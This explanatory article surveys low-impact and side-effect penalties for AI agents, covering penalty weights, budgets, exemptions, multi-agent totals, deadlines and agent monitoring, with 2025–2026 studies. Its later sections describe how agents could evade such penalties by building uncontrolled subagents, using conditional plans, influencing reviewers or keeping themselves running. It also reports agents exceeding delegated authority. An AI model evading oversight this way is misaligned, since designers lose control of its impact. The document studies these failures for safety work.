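Nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered, and the number it preserved was not designed to relate to them. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any one of those goals can be used to detect the damage. They also suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards but is a separate benefit from caution.

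A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, protected green cells better than AUP in two of the four tasks. Only the agent caused changes in those tasks, so the penalty came close to measuring the hidden score directly. But the agent earned less reward, because it was also penalized for harmless changes such as moving a crate. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

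Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary goals and the final penalty weight on the easy version of the building task, and found that more goals did not help.

| Auxiliary goals | Final penalty weight | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
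| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

With four goals the agent earned less than a third as much reward and still caused most of the side effects. With eight it achieved almost nothing. The researchers had expected more goals to help, because in the small gridworlds extra goals had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. They could not explain the difference. The theory behind AUP relies on sampling many goals, so it poorly explains the setting that produced AUP's best large-scale result.

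The main results also come from the same eight environments each agent trained on. When every episode took place in a new environment, the best setting reduced the side-effect score by 22%, from 5.04 to 3.95, with almost no loss of reward. The default setting reduced it by 48% on eight fixed environments.

### Whether impact can be defined without values

Since a random goal can protect green cells, there is some hope that low impact has a simple core that designers could specify without first specifying what people value. Chaotic systems such as the weather are a problem for this idea.

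Suppose a measure has a maximum of 1, and the agent's model of the world is detailed enough to show that every act eventually changes the weather everywhere, so every act scores 1. One plan files the owner's mail and is worth 0.6 on the task, and another wipes the mail server and is worth 0.7. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.1 and 0.2, so the agent wipes the server, as it would with no penalty. With a weight of 1, both totals are negative and the agent does nothing. Because both plans receive the same penalty, no weight makes the agent prefer filing the mail.

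A measure can pass every test in a simple simulation and still fail in this way once the agent's model improves. Better prediction also makes doing nothing more attractive, as Armstrong had noted. Lindner and colleagues still don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, because an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them. They also distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Extreme sensitivity to atypical actions is tolerable, since a useful agent seldom needs to take them.

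Armstrong and Levinstein respond to chaos by comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of this, and Alice wins. The choice of breakfast has an enormous consequence, but the AI had no information beforehand about which breakfast favoured which candidate, so the probability of Alice winning was about the same either way. Lindner and colleagues recommend developing this approach, in which disturbances that the agent did not cause average out. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned it into a working method.

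Using probabilities removes the weather from the calculation, but it doesn't settle which variables to use. Suppose a chemical leak would kill 1,000 of a city's million residents at random. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.001, so a measure that takes the largest change over one variable per resident would barely register the leak. A variable for the total number of deaths would register it fully, but someone has to know that deaths matter to include that variable.

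Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's argument that physical size is the wrong measure of how much an agent has changed the world. In the example, an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Ignoring unpredictable effects doesn't solve the problem, because the shift in the orbits is predictable. Measuring changes to large objects, such as mountains and planets, instead of atoms doesn't solve it either, because the planets themselves move.

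Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It can choose between reactions whose waste ranges from toxic chemicals to harmless oxygen. The penalty favours whichever reaction produces the least waste for a given output, even if that waste is poisonous. If the penalty's weight is raised far enough, the agent shuts the plant down, but no weight makes it prefer releasing a large amount of oxygen to releasing a small amount of poison. The same kind of penalty would also discourage the agent from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost, because that is a change too.

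Relative reachability also makes such a choice, by treating all states equally. If the four-state room also contains a match, there are eight states. Striking the match and breaking the vase are equally irreversible, and each makes half of the states unreachable, so both score 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about some states than others, and suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback. Attainable utility can express these differences through its goals, but Lindner and colleagues object that choosing those goals well brings back the original problem of specifying a reward.

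Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on values but think it could still be much easier to learn than values as a whole. Their reasons are practical:

- **Tolerance for error:** A measure has to be accurate only for small impacts, where the agent is supposed to stay. It can be badly wrong about the relative size of two catastrophes, and overestimating an impact costs usefulness but not safety.
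- **Rough proxies:** Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would be a reliable sign that something they do care about had changed.
- **Agreement:** Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, though not on whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, a designer can use the highest estimate that anyone gives.

The orbit and match examples show that no measure can work without some human judgement. They are not evidence against this weaker claim, and SafeLife gives it a little support, since a goal that nobody chose protected something people wanted to protect. However, the researchers chose the world used in the test, and it contained nothing as large and unimportant as a planet's orbit.

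### Language models and their tools

Researchers have tested very little of this on agents built from language models. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives part of the reason. Existing impact measures require observable states, so they apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds. Advanced agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely. For example, a mail assistant can list the messages in an inbox, but it can't list what recipients will do after reading a message.

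Another difficulty is that attainable utility measures what the agent can do. If the assistant moves 9,000 messages into a folder named "Old", it can still find any of them almost at once, so its attainable utilities hardly change, but the owner may never find her lease again. A useful measure for an assistant would probably have to track what the owner can do instead.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the structure of AUP but replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions, so a designer no longer has to calculate the best possible result for each auxiliary goal. It also adjusts the penalty weight while the agent runs and proves limits on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, though someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which is about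 agents that accept human correction, cites the original AUP paper.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer to measurement by estimating an agent's empowerment, or how much influence it has, from the text of its interactions. This suggests that researchers can estimate related quantities without a complete list of states. But empowerment doesn't measure how much the agent has changed its surroundings. An agent could swap a vase for a dish of sushi without losing any influence, so a measure based on falls in empowerment would miss the change.

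Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, cite relative reachability but take a simpler approach. They built a simulated office in which every tool has a label for its effect. A tool may compute something without touching the state, read the state, write to it in a way that someone can correct later, or do something destructive. Each tool also has a list of the items it reads and writes. A program then replays the agent's actions and fails the task if anything outside the goal has changed, regardless of the size of the change.

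Before extra training, the small open model Qwen3-4B changed unrelated items in 10% of the office tasks. Afterwards it completed at least 99% of the tasks, so such changes had almost disappeared. The training carried over less well to a simulated shop with tools new to the model. Its success rate there rose from 74% to 83%, but the number of payments, cancellations and refunds it made without confirmation also rose, from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. These models were given the names and descriptions of the tools but not the effect labels. Another version, trained with the labels included and some of the tools renamed, made 19 such unconfirmed changes.

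Assigning the labels also requires the judgement that a formula was supposed to replace. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive because people will have read it. A measure based only on the mailbox would rate the email as a tiny change, since it adds just one message. The researchers could label every tool in the simulation by hand. Outside the simulation, many tools already have labels of this kind, but Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found the labels too coarse for predicting what a particular call will do.

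## Weighing the penalty and exempting wanted effects

A designer who can measure impact still has to decide how much of it a finished task is worth. Armstrong and Levinstein have the agent maximise

U = u − μR

where u is the reward for the task, R is the impact and μ is the penalty weight, which was β or λ in the earlier formulas.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have a maximum that the agent can approach fairly easily. If u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing scores 0, no plan with an impact above 1/μ can beat doing nothing, because its total would be negative. Without a maximum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any amount of damage. With μ = 1, an agent that scores 1 for every paperclip would accept an impact of a million to make two million paperclips.

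### Three plans and one weight

Suppose the mail assistant can follow a careful plan that archives the newsletters or a reckless plan that deletes everything more than a year old, or it can do nothing.

| Penalty weight | Careful (reward 0.9, impact 0.1) | Reckless (reward 1.0, impact 0.6) | Nothing (reward 0, impact 0) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0 | Reckless plan |
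| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | Careful plan |
| 5 | 0.40 | −2.00 | 0 | Careful plan |
| 10 | −0.10 | −5.00 | 0 | Nothing |

The reckless plan earns 0.1 more reward than the careful plan but has 0.5 more impact, so the agent prefers it at any penalty weight below 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The careful plan earns 0.9 for an impact of 0.1, so at weights above 9 it scores lower than doing nothing. The agent therefore chooses the careful plan only at weights between 0.2 and 9. Below that range the penalty is too small to prevent the reckless plan, and above it the agent leaves the owner's mail untouched.

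Both ends of the range depend on which plans the agent can find. If it finds another harmful plan with a reward of 1.0 and a measured impact of only 0.12, the careful plan needs a weight above 5. The range may also be empty. If archiving the newsletters had an impact of 0.55 instead of 0.1, the careful plan would need a weight above 2 to beat the reckless one and below about 1.6 to beat doing nothing.

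### Searching for a weight that works

Designers rarely know these numbers in advance. Lindner and colleagues quote a loose interpretation of the weight as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be, which is sensible but doesn't produce a number. In *Position*, which covers penalties in deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out that a weight's effect is hard to predict even within one task, and that a value that works for one task may fail on the next.

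The usual method is to start with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this especially safe. A designer might take a million steps through the range where nothing happens, and the next step might skip the safe range. In the inbox example, a designer who starts at 100 and subtracts 10 each time gets an assistant that is idle at 10 and reckless at 0.

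Halving the weight would work better here. Starting from 100, the search would try 50, 25, 12.5 and then 6.25, where the assistant archives the newsletters. Halving can't skip a range whose top is more than twice its bottom, provided the search starts above it. A designer who starts at 1 may already be below the range.

A good impact measure leaves a wide range of workable values for the penalty weight μ. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, some useful plan has reward r and impact I, and every catastrophe has at least k times that impact. The useful plan beats doing nothing when μ is below r/I, and beats every catastrophe when μ is above (1 − r)/((k − 1)I). With r = 0.5 and k = 10, the upper limit on μ is nine times the lower limit. The designer can calculate these limits without listing every plan, but they hold only if the measure gives every catastrophe at least ten times the impact of the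 useful plan.

Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not be able to tell when the search has left the safe range, because the agent might foresee long-term effects of its plan that nobody else does. A weight that seems to produce a tidy inbox may have produced something worse that will take a year to show up.

The right weight for the penalty isn't obvious, even in a game where researchers can measure all the damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports tests of a simple penalty at several weights on four tasks, with 100 levels per task and ten attempts at each level. The penalty almost always reduced performance, and no weight was clearly the right one.

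### A budget instead of a weight

An *impact budget* is a fixed maximum on impact, and the agent chooses the highest-reward plan that stays within it. In the original example, the agent chooses the careful plan under any budget from 0.1 to just under 0.6. If the careful plan's impact is 0.55 instead, the agent still chooses it under a budget of 0.57, although no penalty weight would lead it to do so.

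Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in continuous problems. In their example, no weight produces the best solution that just meets the limit. Every weight gives either a solution that breaks the limit or one that stays far below it and does much worse at the task. This can't happen if the problem is *convex*, which roughly means that mixing two solutions never gives a worse result than the same mix of their scores. Deep learning problems are rarely convex.

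An owner can also understand a budget such as "delete at most 50 messages" and count the deletions afterwards, but she can't tell what a weight of 0.7 permits. Ramirez and colleagues add that budgets help with accountability, because raising a budget openly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a weight relaxes it just as much but can pass for routine tuning.

Searching for a weight can also take a lot of computation. In one example, a neural network had to have at least half of its connections set to zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, while a method that works with the limit directly can meet it in one. One such method keeps the penalty but adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the system is over the limit and lowering it while the system is under.

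A self-adjusting weight rises only after the system has exceeded the limit. That is fine in a simulation, but it offers little protection if the first overrun wipes a mail server. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a system may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data.

A budget's main weakness is that it doesn't penalise impact below the limit. With a budget of 0.55, the assistant would prefer a plan with a reward of 0.91 and an impact of 0.5 to the careful plan, even though it has five times the impact and only 0.01 more reward. With a penalty weight of 1 instead of a budget, the careful plan would score 0.80 and the other plan 0.41. A designer can use both, with a budget to rule out the worst plans and a small weight to discourage unnecessary impact below the limit.

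In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi replaces the search with a rule. He limits the task reward and makes the weight on impact so large that even the smallest penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain on the task. He proves that the best policy then has no measured impact. The proof covers a one-step game in which the agent can always wait for a human's permission, and waiting carries no penalty. For the three plans in the inbox, the same rule would set the weight above 10, and the assistant would do nothing.

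### Penalties that can grow without limit

Armstrong and Levinstein put no maximum on R, so that more damage always means a larger penalty. (Their "twenty billion questions" formula is an exception, because a gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1. With that formula, the weight has to be above 1 before a plan with the greatest possible impact is sure to lose to doing nothing.)

If the impact penalty has no upper limit, remote possibilities can dominate the agent's decisions. Suppose a plan has a one in a trillion chance of an impact of a quadrillion. That adds 1,000 to the expected impact, while the whole task is worth at most 1. If doing nothing avoids the risk, the agent does nothing. If the risk remains even then, perhaps because of something the agent did earlier, it has a reason to neglect the mail and put all its effort into making the event even less likely. A designer can create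 this problem by accident, for instance by using a measure that divides by a number very close to zero. Tests may not reveal the problem, because an agent has to be quite capable before it considers such unlikely scenarios.

Capping the penalty prevents this, but once the penalty reaches the cap, the agent has no reason to avoid further damage. The designer's choice of cap also determines how much risk of catastrophe the agent will accept to finish its task. With a weight of 1 and a cap of 10, a 1% chance of catastrophe adds only 0.1 to the expected penalty, and the agent would accept up to a 10% chance in return for the full reward. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require a cap of a million.

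### Which effects of success should be free

Armstrong and Levinstein's most serious worry about the penalty's weight is that there may be no safe setting, because success itself has effects. People might report and discuss the fact that an AI had done something useful, and this might influence AI development, economic policy or even philosophy. If all of that counts as impact, the AI has to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

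An AI that cures cancer has this problem in an extreme form, because patients live longer, hospitals lose income and the world's population rises. If the designer exempts none of these effects, the AI has a reason to offset them, for example by killing as many people as it saved.

If the penalty exempts every consequence of success, it allows too much. Suppose someone asks an AI to paint all cars pink. Owners will notice and probably be startled, and nobody wants the AI to stop them from noticing. But if the AI uses paint made of self-replicating machines, the paint may keep spreading after the cars are finished, and the exemption would cover that too, because it is also a consequence of painting the cars.

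If an AI is told to paint a car pink, people can easily tell that surprising the owner is harmless and consuming the neighbourhood is a disaster. But a rule that exempts only acceptable consequences from the penalty needs a definition of "acceptable", and designers turned to low impact largely to avoid writing one. They could instead exempt only what typically follows from success, since most ways of painting the car surprise its owner and very few consume the neighbourhood. This rule fails for an AI that shuts down a nuclear power station. If a typical shutdown released some radioactivity, the rule would exempt that release, but the AI should still try to release less.

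Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave alone the effects caused by reaching the goal and could undo the rest. This seems to handle the paint, as long as the diagram separates the colour of the car, which causes the owner's surprise, from the material of the paint, which causes the spreading. A coarser diagram with one entry for "car painted" would exempt both effects. Even a detailed diagram would exempt crashes caused by a pink so bright it dazzled other drivers. The method also needs a definite goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks where the agent earns reward bit by bit.

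For a small task, a designer might list the permitted effects. The inbox owner could allow new folders and fewer unread messages, and count everything else toward the penalty.

### Comparing with a lucky success

Armstrong and Levinstein's own approach changes what the penalty compares. In its simplest form, the AI sends a message, and the penalty compares the future with the AI to the future without it, given that the same message was sent in both. A random process must be able to produce the message so that the second future is possible. The message then adds nothing to the penalty, while anything else the AI does still counts towards it. However, this does not make the message itself safe.

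A more useful version of the penalty compares only futures that contain the same success. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random draw would have picked one if the AI had been off. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares only futures in which they announce that it did. The owners are richer in both, so their wealth doesn't count as impact. Taking over the stock exchange would count, because a lucky draw would not have led to that. The AI's job is to raise the chance of success above the random draw's 1 in 1,000.

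The announcement is only a point of comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that making the announcement the AI's goal would be very dangerous, presumably because the AI could bring it about without the success.

The same comparison would work fairly well for the pink cars. If human painters had done the job, the owners would still have noticed, but the paint would not have spread. The comparison is harder to apply to curing cancer. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, but a future in which a cure turns up by luck may be so improbable that the AI has little basis for predicting it.

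### Two AIs and one asteroid

Armstrong's 2015 post *high impact from low impact* first described another way to get a single large effect. In its example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can destroy it if someone supplies the right coordinates. Saving the planet would be an enormous impact, so a single low-impact AI would refuse to help.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use two AIs, Alice, who supplies the x-coordinate, and Bob, who supplies the y-coordinate. Each AI's objective counts only what happens if the other is off. Neither has to hold a false belief. Alice may be almost certain that Bob is on, but her score doesn't depend on that case.

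If Bob is off, the laser will miss because its y-coordinate is wrong. The correct x-coordinate then changes almost nothing, so Alice can supply it without a penalty. Bob reasons the same way about y. Both are in fact on, so the laser gets both correct coordinates and destroys the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape or hide something dangerous in her answer, that would have a large impact even with Bob off, so her penalty should deter her.

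The task has to split into parts that are useless separately. Even a yes-or-no answer could be split this way between two AIs. One AI answers an unimportant question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the other reports whether that answer matches the answer to the important question. Neither report alone gives any information about the important answer.

The scheme could still fail in several ways:

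- **Another source for the missing coordinate:** One commenter on the 2015 post objected that Alice must give some chance to people getting the right y-coordinate elsewhere. If so, her answer might save the planet even with Bob off, and her penalty would discourage her from giving it.
- **Harm hidden by the asteroid:** In the case that Alice cares about, the asteroid hits. Another commenter imagined her funding extra computers with a Ponzi scheme, sold only to people who would not want their money back before the impact. In her calculation, the scheme never collapses.
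- **Evidence that the other AI is on:** If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, they may meet. Each then has to act as if the other were off while looking straight at it, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.
- **A conditional plan:** Alice could build a robot that behaves well if Bob is off and does anything at all if he is on. Armstrong called this a critical flaw in a follow-up, *high impact from low impact continued*. He suggested also rewarding Alice for output that would not let a superintelligent observer work out that Bob's status mattered, but he considered the idea unfinished.

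Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), questioned whether the scheme is needed. If people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a system that only does mathematics. If they don't, and the AI has to work out the physics, a "correct" x-coordinate might work through a mechanism nobody intended.

### Low impact and low side effects

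Wanted effects need exempting because the penalty is measured from a world in which the AI does nothing. In *Low impact versus low side effects*, Armstrong (2017) distinguishes this approach from one that starts with the result people want. Both approaches measure distance from a baseline over a long list of variables, but they weight the variables differently.

His example is an AI that raises the surface temperature of Venus by one degree while working on a cure for cancer. If the AI is meant to have low side effects, this hardly matters, because people would gladly accept slightly different weather on Venus in return for the cure. If it is meant to be low-impact, the change is a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could heat a distant planet, which means the attempt to contain it has failed. The temperature of Venus therefore deserves more weight than almost anything on Earth.

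Low impact and low side effects also have different baselines. A low-impact AI can always reach its baseline by doing nothing, so it needs special arrangements to be useful. For low side effects, the baseline might be a world with no cancer and no terrible consequences. Curing cancer then needs no exemption, because the cure is already part of the baseline.

But the AI may be unable to reach that world and have to accept one kind of shortfall to reduce another. Armstrong imagines it taking control of everyone's brain. This might add a small penalty for a few variables, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, but the AI could then direct human behaviour so that everything else matched the baseline.

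## Whose actions count, and over what period

Most of the limits described so far apply to one agent. If the charity's manager runs 20 copies of an agent and limits each to 30 edits an hour, together they can make 600 edits an hour. If each edit is to a different page, they could change every page of the 3,000-page handbook in five hours without any copy breaking its limit.

The total is roughly

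change per action × actions per hour × copies × hours

A rate limit fixes only the second of these factors, and the other three can grow.

### Many agents and many small steps

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour on average, not much faster than the manager's limit. Holding every agent to 30 an hour would still allow them 900,000 decisions an hour in total.

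Hours add up across copies too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked in parallel on an AI safety problem for more than 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each. A four-day (96-hour) limit per agent would have allowed the whole project.

A limit on single steps has a similar gap. Suppose an assistant has to ask its owner before taking any step with an impact above 0.01. It could take a thousand steps just under that limit, with a total impact of almost 10, without ever asking. A penalty on the summed impact of all the steps closes this gap. With a weight of 1, the assistant would lose almost 10 points for the thousand steps, as much as for a single step with that impact.

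### Two agents that each have no impact

Adding up the impact of several agents is harder than adding up the impact of several steps. Suppose two assistants share the job of deleting 1,000 old messages, and either will finish the job if the other stops. Each assistant compares the result with what would happen if it did nothing. Since the other would then delete all 1,000 messages, each calculates its own impact as 0. But if neither had run, the owner would still have the messages. Armstrong was the first to point out this *backup problem*.

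An agent might create a backup for itself. Building one during a first task seems harmless, because the two agents together take the same steps that the first would have taken alone. On the next task, however, each can calculate that its own actions make no difference. The designer could count the backup's effect on later tasks as part of the impact of building it. But an agent that tries to keep its impact low across tasks has a reason to influence which tasks people give it.

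Individual impacts can also add up to more than the total harm. If the owner's lease exists in two folders and each assistant deletes one copy, either could have saved the lease by doing nothing. The loss of the lease is therefore counted in each assistant's impact, so it is counted twice although the owner lost only one lease.

Comparing the result with a world in which both assistants are off gives the right total in both cases. However, a shared penalty based on this total may not change what either assistant does. If the first stays idle, the second deletes all 1,000 messages and the penalty is the same, so neither gains by holding back alone. The penalty works only if a single process chooses the actions of both, for instance because the designer trains them as one system. (The two AIs that aim Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid laser exploit the gap between individual and joint impact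 on purpose.)

### Giving an ability to another system

An agent can also get around a penalty by building a subagent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an example on a small grid. A robot earns 1 point, discounted for delay, when any robot first steps on a blue button. The designer doesn't want the robot to get better at reaching a red button, which starts eight moves away. If pressing the red button earned 1 point, the most the robot could get for it from the start, with a discount factor of 0.95, would be 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The designer uses the inaction baseline and penalises any rise above that value.

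The short corridor to the blue button passes the red one. From there the robot could reach the red button in one move, so the value would rise to 0.95 and trigger the penalty. If the penalty weight is high, the robot takes a 28-move route instead, which makes the blue button worth only 0.24.

But the robot could also build a second robot from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor, which takes nine moves. If building the second robot takes five moves, the blue button is worth 0.49. There is no penalty, because the formula measures only what the first robot could achieve, and the first robot is still eight moves from the red button.

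This works only if the first robot can't redirect the second. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, the button would be one move away and the penalty would apply. The first robot therefore avoids the penalty by giving up control, which a designer worried about power would not want.

A penalty for losing an ability is harder to avoid. Suppose the robot is penalised if it can no longer reach the red button, and it has only one set of legs. If it gives the legs to an independent second robot, it can't reach the button and is penalised. If it gives them to a robot that obeys its orders, it can still get the button pressed, so it hasn't lost the ability.

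These results depend on the inaction baseline. Under stepwise inaction, the first robot can program the second to wait for two moves, so that switching it on doesn't affect how quickly the first could reach the red button. The first robot then does nothing, which is never penalised under this baseline, and the second can do whatever the first programmed it to do. Armstrong's results for the different kinds of penalty are as follows.

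| What the penalty measures | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction, with no further look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | Still works | Avoided |
| Losses in the agent's own ability | Still works | Avoided |
| Gains in the agent's own ability | Mostly avoided | Avoided |

Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which counts only losses. Naiff and Goel add that gains in power also weaken penalties on losses, because a powerful enough agent can do something drastic and still be able to achieve as much as before. They also note that the agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building a subagent.

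To include what the subagent is able to do, the designer would need to define a subagent, and Armstrong points out that a rolling boulder could serve the same purpose as one. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to go south, and little more sense to ask this about a robot whose fixed program sends it straight ahead. The agent may not need a second object. If it disables its own ability to turn, it can walk past the red button without ever becoming able to step on it.

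Readers of the post disagreed about the lesson. One commenter thought the penalty failed because it treated people and subagents alike, and asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on many things, including Carl's age, so the commenter expected that a robust measure would have to be complicated. Another replied that responsibility was irrelevant and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. The SafeLife results partly support this reply, but they came from agents working alone.

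Armstrong's results come from reasoning about small examples, not from experiments. An agent that has to keep many different abilities constant would find the trick harder, though it would only have to lower its penalty, not remove it. Releasing something it can't control is also a risk for the agent. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, says that such an agent has to avoid creating intelligent subsystems or keep them "weak, contained, or aligned fully with her goals". An agent that could not do this might prefer to take the long route itself.

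### Delegation that users did not authorise

Coding agents already use subagents. Willison, a software developer, describes one that searched the code of his blog for a few seconds and reported what the main agent needed to know before making a change. The main agent paused while it waited, but an agent can also run several subagents in parallel. One person may also start several agents. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers often used coding agents in concurrent sessions.

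These agents usually wait for their subagents' results, so they have more control than Armstrong's robot. However, the user may not have agreed to the delegation. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of agents handling delegated work in ways users had not expected, from 163,487 Reddit posts dated January 2025 to June 2026. In 42 of these reports, the agent had exceeded its authority when passing work to subagents, for example by creating unnecessary ones or giving them too many permissions.

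That is only 0.6% of the reports, but Reddit posts are a poor guide to how often something happens. The researchers surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. Participants rated unauthorised delegation as relatively severe and hard to notice, and users can't report subagents they never noticed. These ratings are rough, because between 14 and 17 people rated each type of failure.

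The most common complaint on Reddit, with 1,017 reports, was that agents kept running without making progress. One user said that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A survey participant described setting explicit time and iteration limits after such a failure, and requiring approval before the agent expanded the task.

### How far ahead to look

A time limit on an agent's work doesn't limit how long its effects last. Suppose the mail assistant spends one minute creating a filter that will start deleting old messages in 30 days. If the penalty covers only the next week, the deletions don't count.

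Naiff and Goel say that the look-ahead has to be long enough to include delayed effects, but it is hard to choose that length without already knowing what the effects are. Looking further ahead also makes the prediction less reliable and includes more of what other people do in response. Discounting can cancel much of the benefit of looking further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, harm a year from now counts for less than 3% of the same harm today.

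A designer could instead limit how long the agent's creations last. If every filter expires after a week, a look-ahead of just over a week covers everything the filter does directly. It still might not cover the consequences, since the owner may not need her deleted lease until she moves out. She would also have to renew the filters she wants to keep.

A longer look-ahead can also help with subagents, depending on what the prediction assumes about the first agent. In Armstrong's example, the second robot can be programmed to behave well only while the first follows the course the prediction assumes. If the prediction assumes the first robot will do something but it does nothing, the second is free to misbehave as soon as the first departs from the assumed course. The prediction can close this loophole by assuming that the first robot does nothing, since that matches its actual behaviour.

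### Whether a deadline ends the task

Another way to limit the period is to put a deadline on the goal. An agent with a narrow, short-term goal should have little use for extra money, computers or influence, because acquiring them takes time. If the inbox owner wants her lease found as soon as possible, building a data centre first would only delay the result. On this view, narrow goals are less dangerous than broad ones even for a very capable system.

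The goal of finding the lease "as soon as possible" specifies that the agent should finish the task quickly, but not when it should stop working. After finding the lease, the agent can't be completely certain that it has the right document. Bostrom argued that a powerful system might keep acquiring resources to check its work, because each check makes success slightly more certain. A goal of finding the lease within ten minutes avoids this, because nothing the agent does after that can change whether it succeeded in time.

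The same argument may extend to goals that repeat, such as keeping the inbox below 50 messages at the end of every week. An agent that seized the world's computers to recount this week's messages would risk human resistance, which could stop it from meeting next week's target. That risk is probably greater than the chance of a miscount after thousands of checks. But the argument holds only if people are able to resist. A repeating goal also gives the agent a reason to keep itself running from one week to the next, which a single ten-minute task does not.

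The argument for deadlines has other weaknesses. If the agent's score depends on what a reviewer decides next week, the agent has a reason to influence the reviewer after the ten minutes end. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, a series of ten-minute jobs may add up to a much longer project. And training may not give an agent the goal its designer wrote down, in which case the deadline applies to the wrong goal.

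A deadline also makes the agent hurry. Suppose a careful search for the lease takes 25 minutes and a careless one, which deletes everything in its way, takes eight. An agent rewarded only for finding the lease within ten minutes will choose the careless search unless the penalty for the damage outweighs the reward. "Stop after ten minutes and tell me what you've found" sets the same time limit without requiring the agent to finish, so it can search carefully and report which folders it has checked.

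### What it costs to limit the total

The manager could limit all the copies together by giving them one shared allowance. She can check about 240 edits a day, so she might allow 240 in total, however many copies she runs. Each copy would have to check a shared counter before editing, and one copy stuck in a loop could use up the day's allowance. The counter also would not count edits by any agent that a colleague started from another account.

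A cumulative budget covers the whole job. With a budget of 1, an assistant whose steps each have an impact just under 0.01 would have to stop after about 100 steps instead of continuing for a thousand. But the budget may run out partway through a change, leaving half the handbook with the new phone number and half with the old one. An agent that runs for months will use up any fixed budget, so someone has to decide when to renew it. If it renews automatically every day, it limits only each day's impact.

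Delegated work can count against the budget of the agent that delegated it, as it does in Concordat, so that an agent gains no extra allowance by splitting up a task. The software has to record which agent started which, and that record ends when the work passes to a person. If an AI assistant persuades a colleague to delete some files, counting her deletions against the assistant would make ordinary advice look high-impact, but ignoring them would leave open the loophole that Naiff and Goel describe.

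Designers could avoid tracing responsibility by measuring all change in the world, for example by counting every changed page in the handbook, whoever changed it. An edit would then count the same whether the agent, a copy or a subagent made it. But people's edits would also use up the agent's allowance, which would encourage the agent to interfere with their work. Comparing the handbook with an inaction baseline, the state it would be in with all the agents off, would leave out people's independent edits, but someone would have to predict that state.

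Banning subagents and parallel copies is the easiest rule to state, but it gives up their speed. A single agent working nonstop would need more than 33 days to do the nine-agent project's 800 hours of work.

Anthropic monitors its agents as a group as well as individually. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system analyses the agents' activity afterwards, and the company says the monitoring is meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much the monitors miss.

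## Limiting how hard an agent optimises

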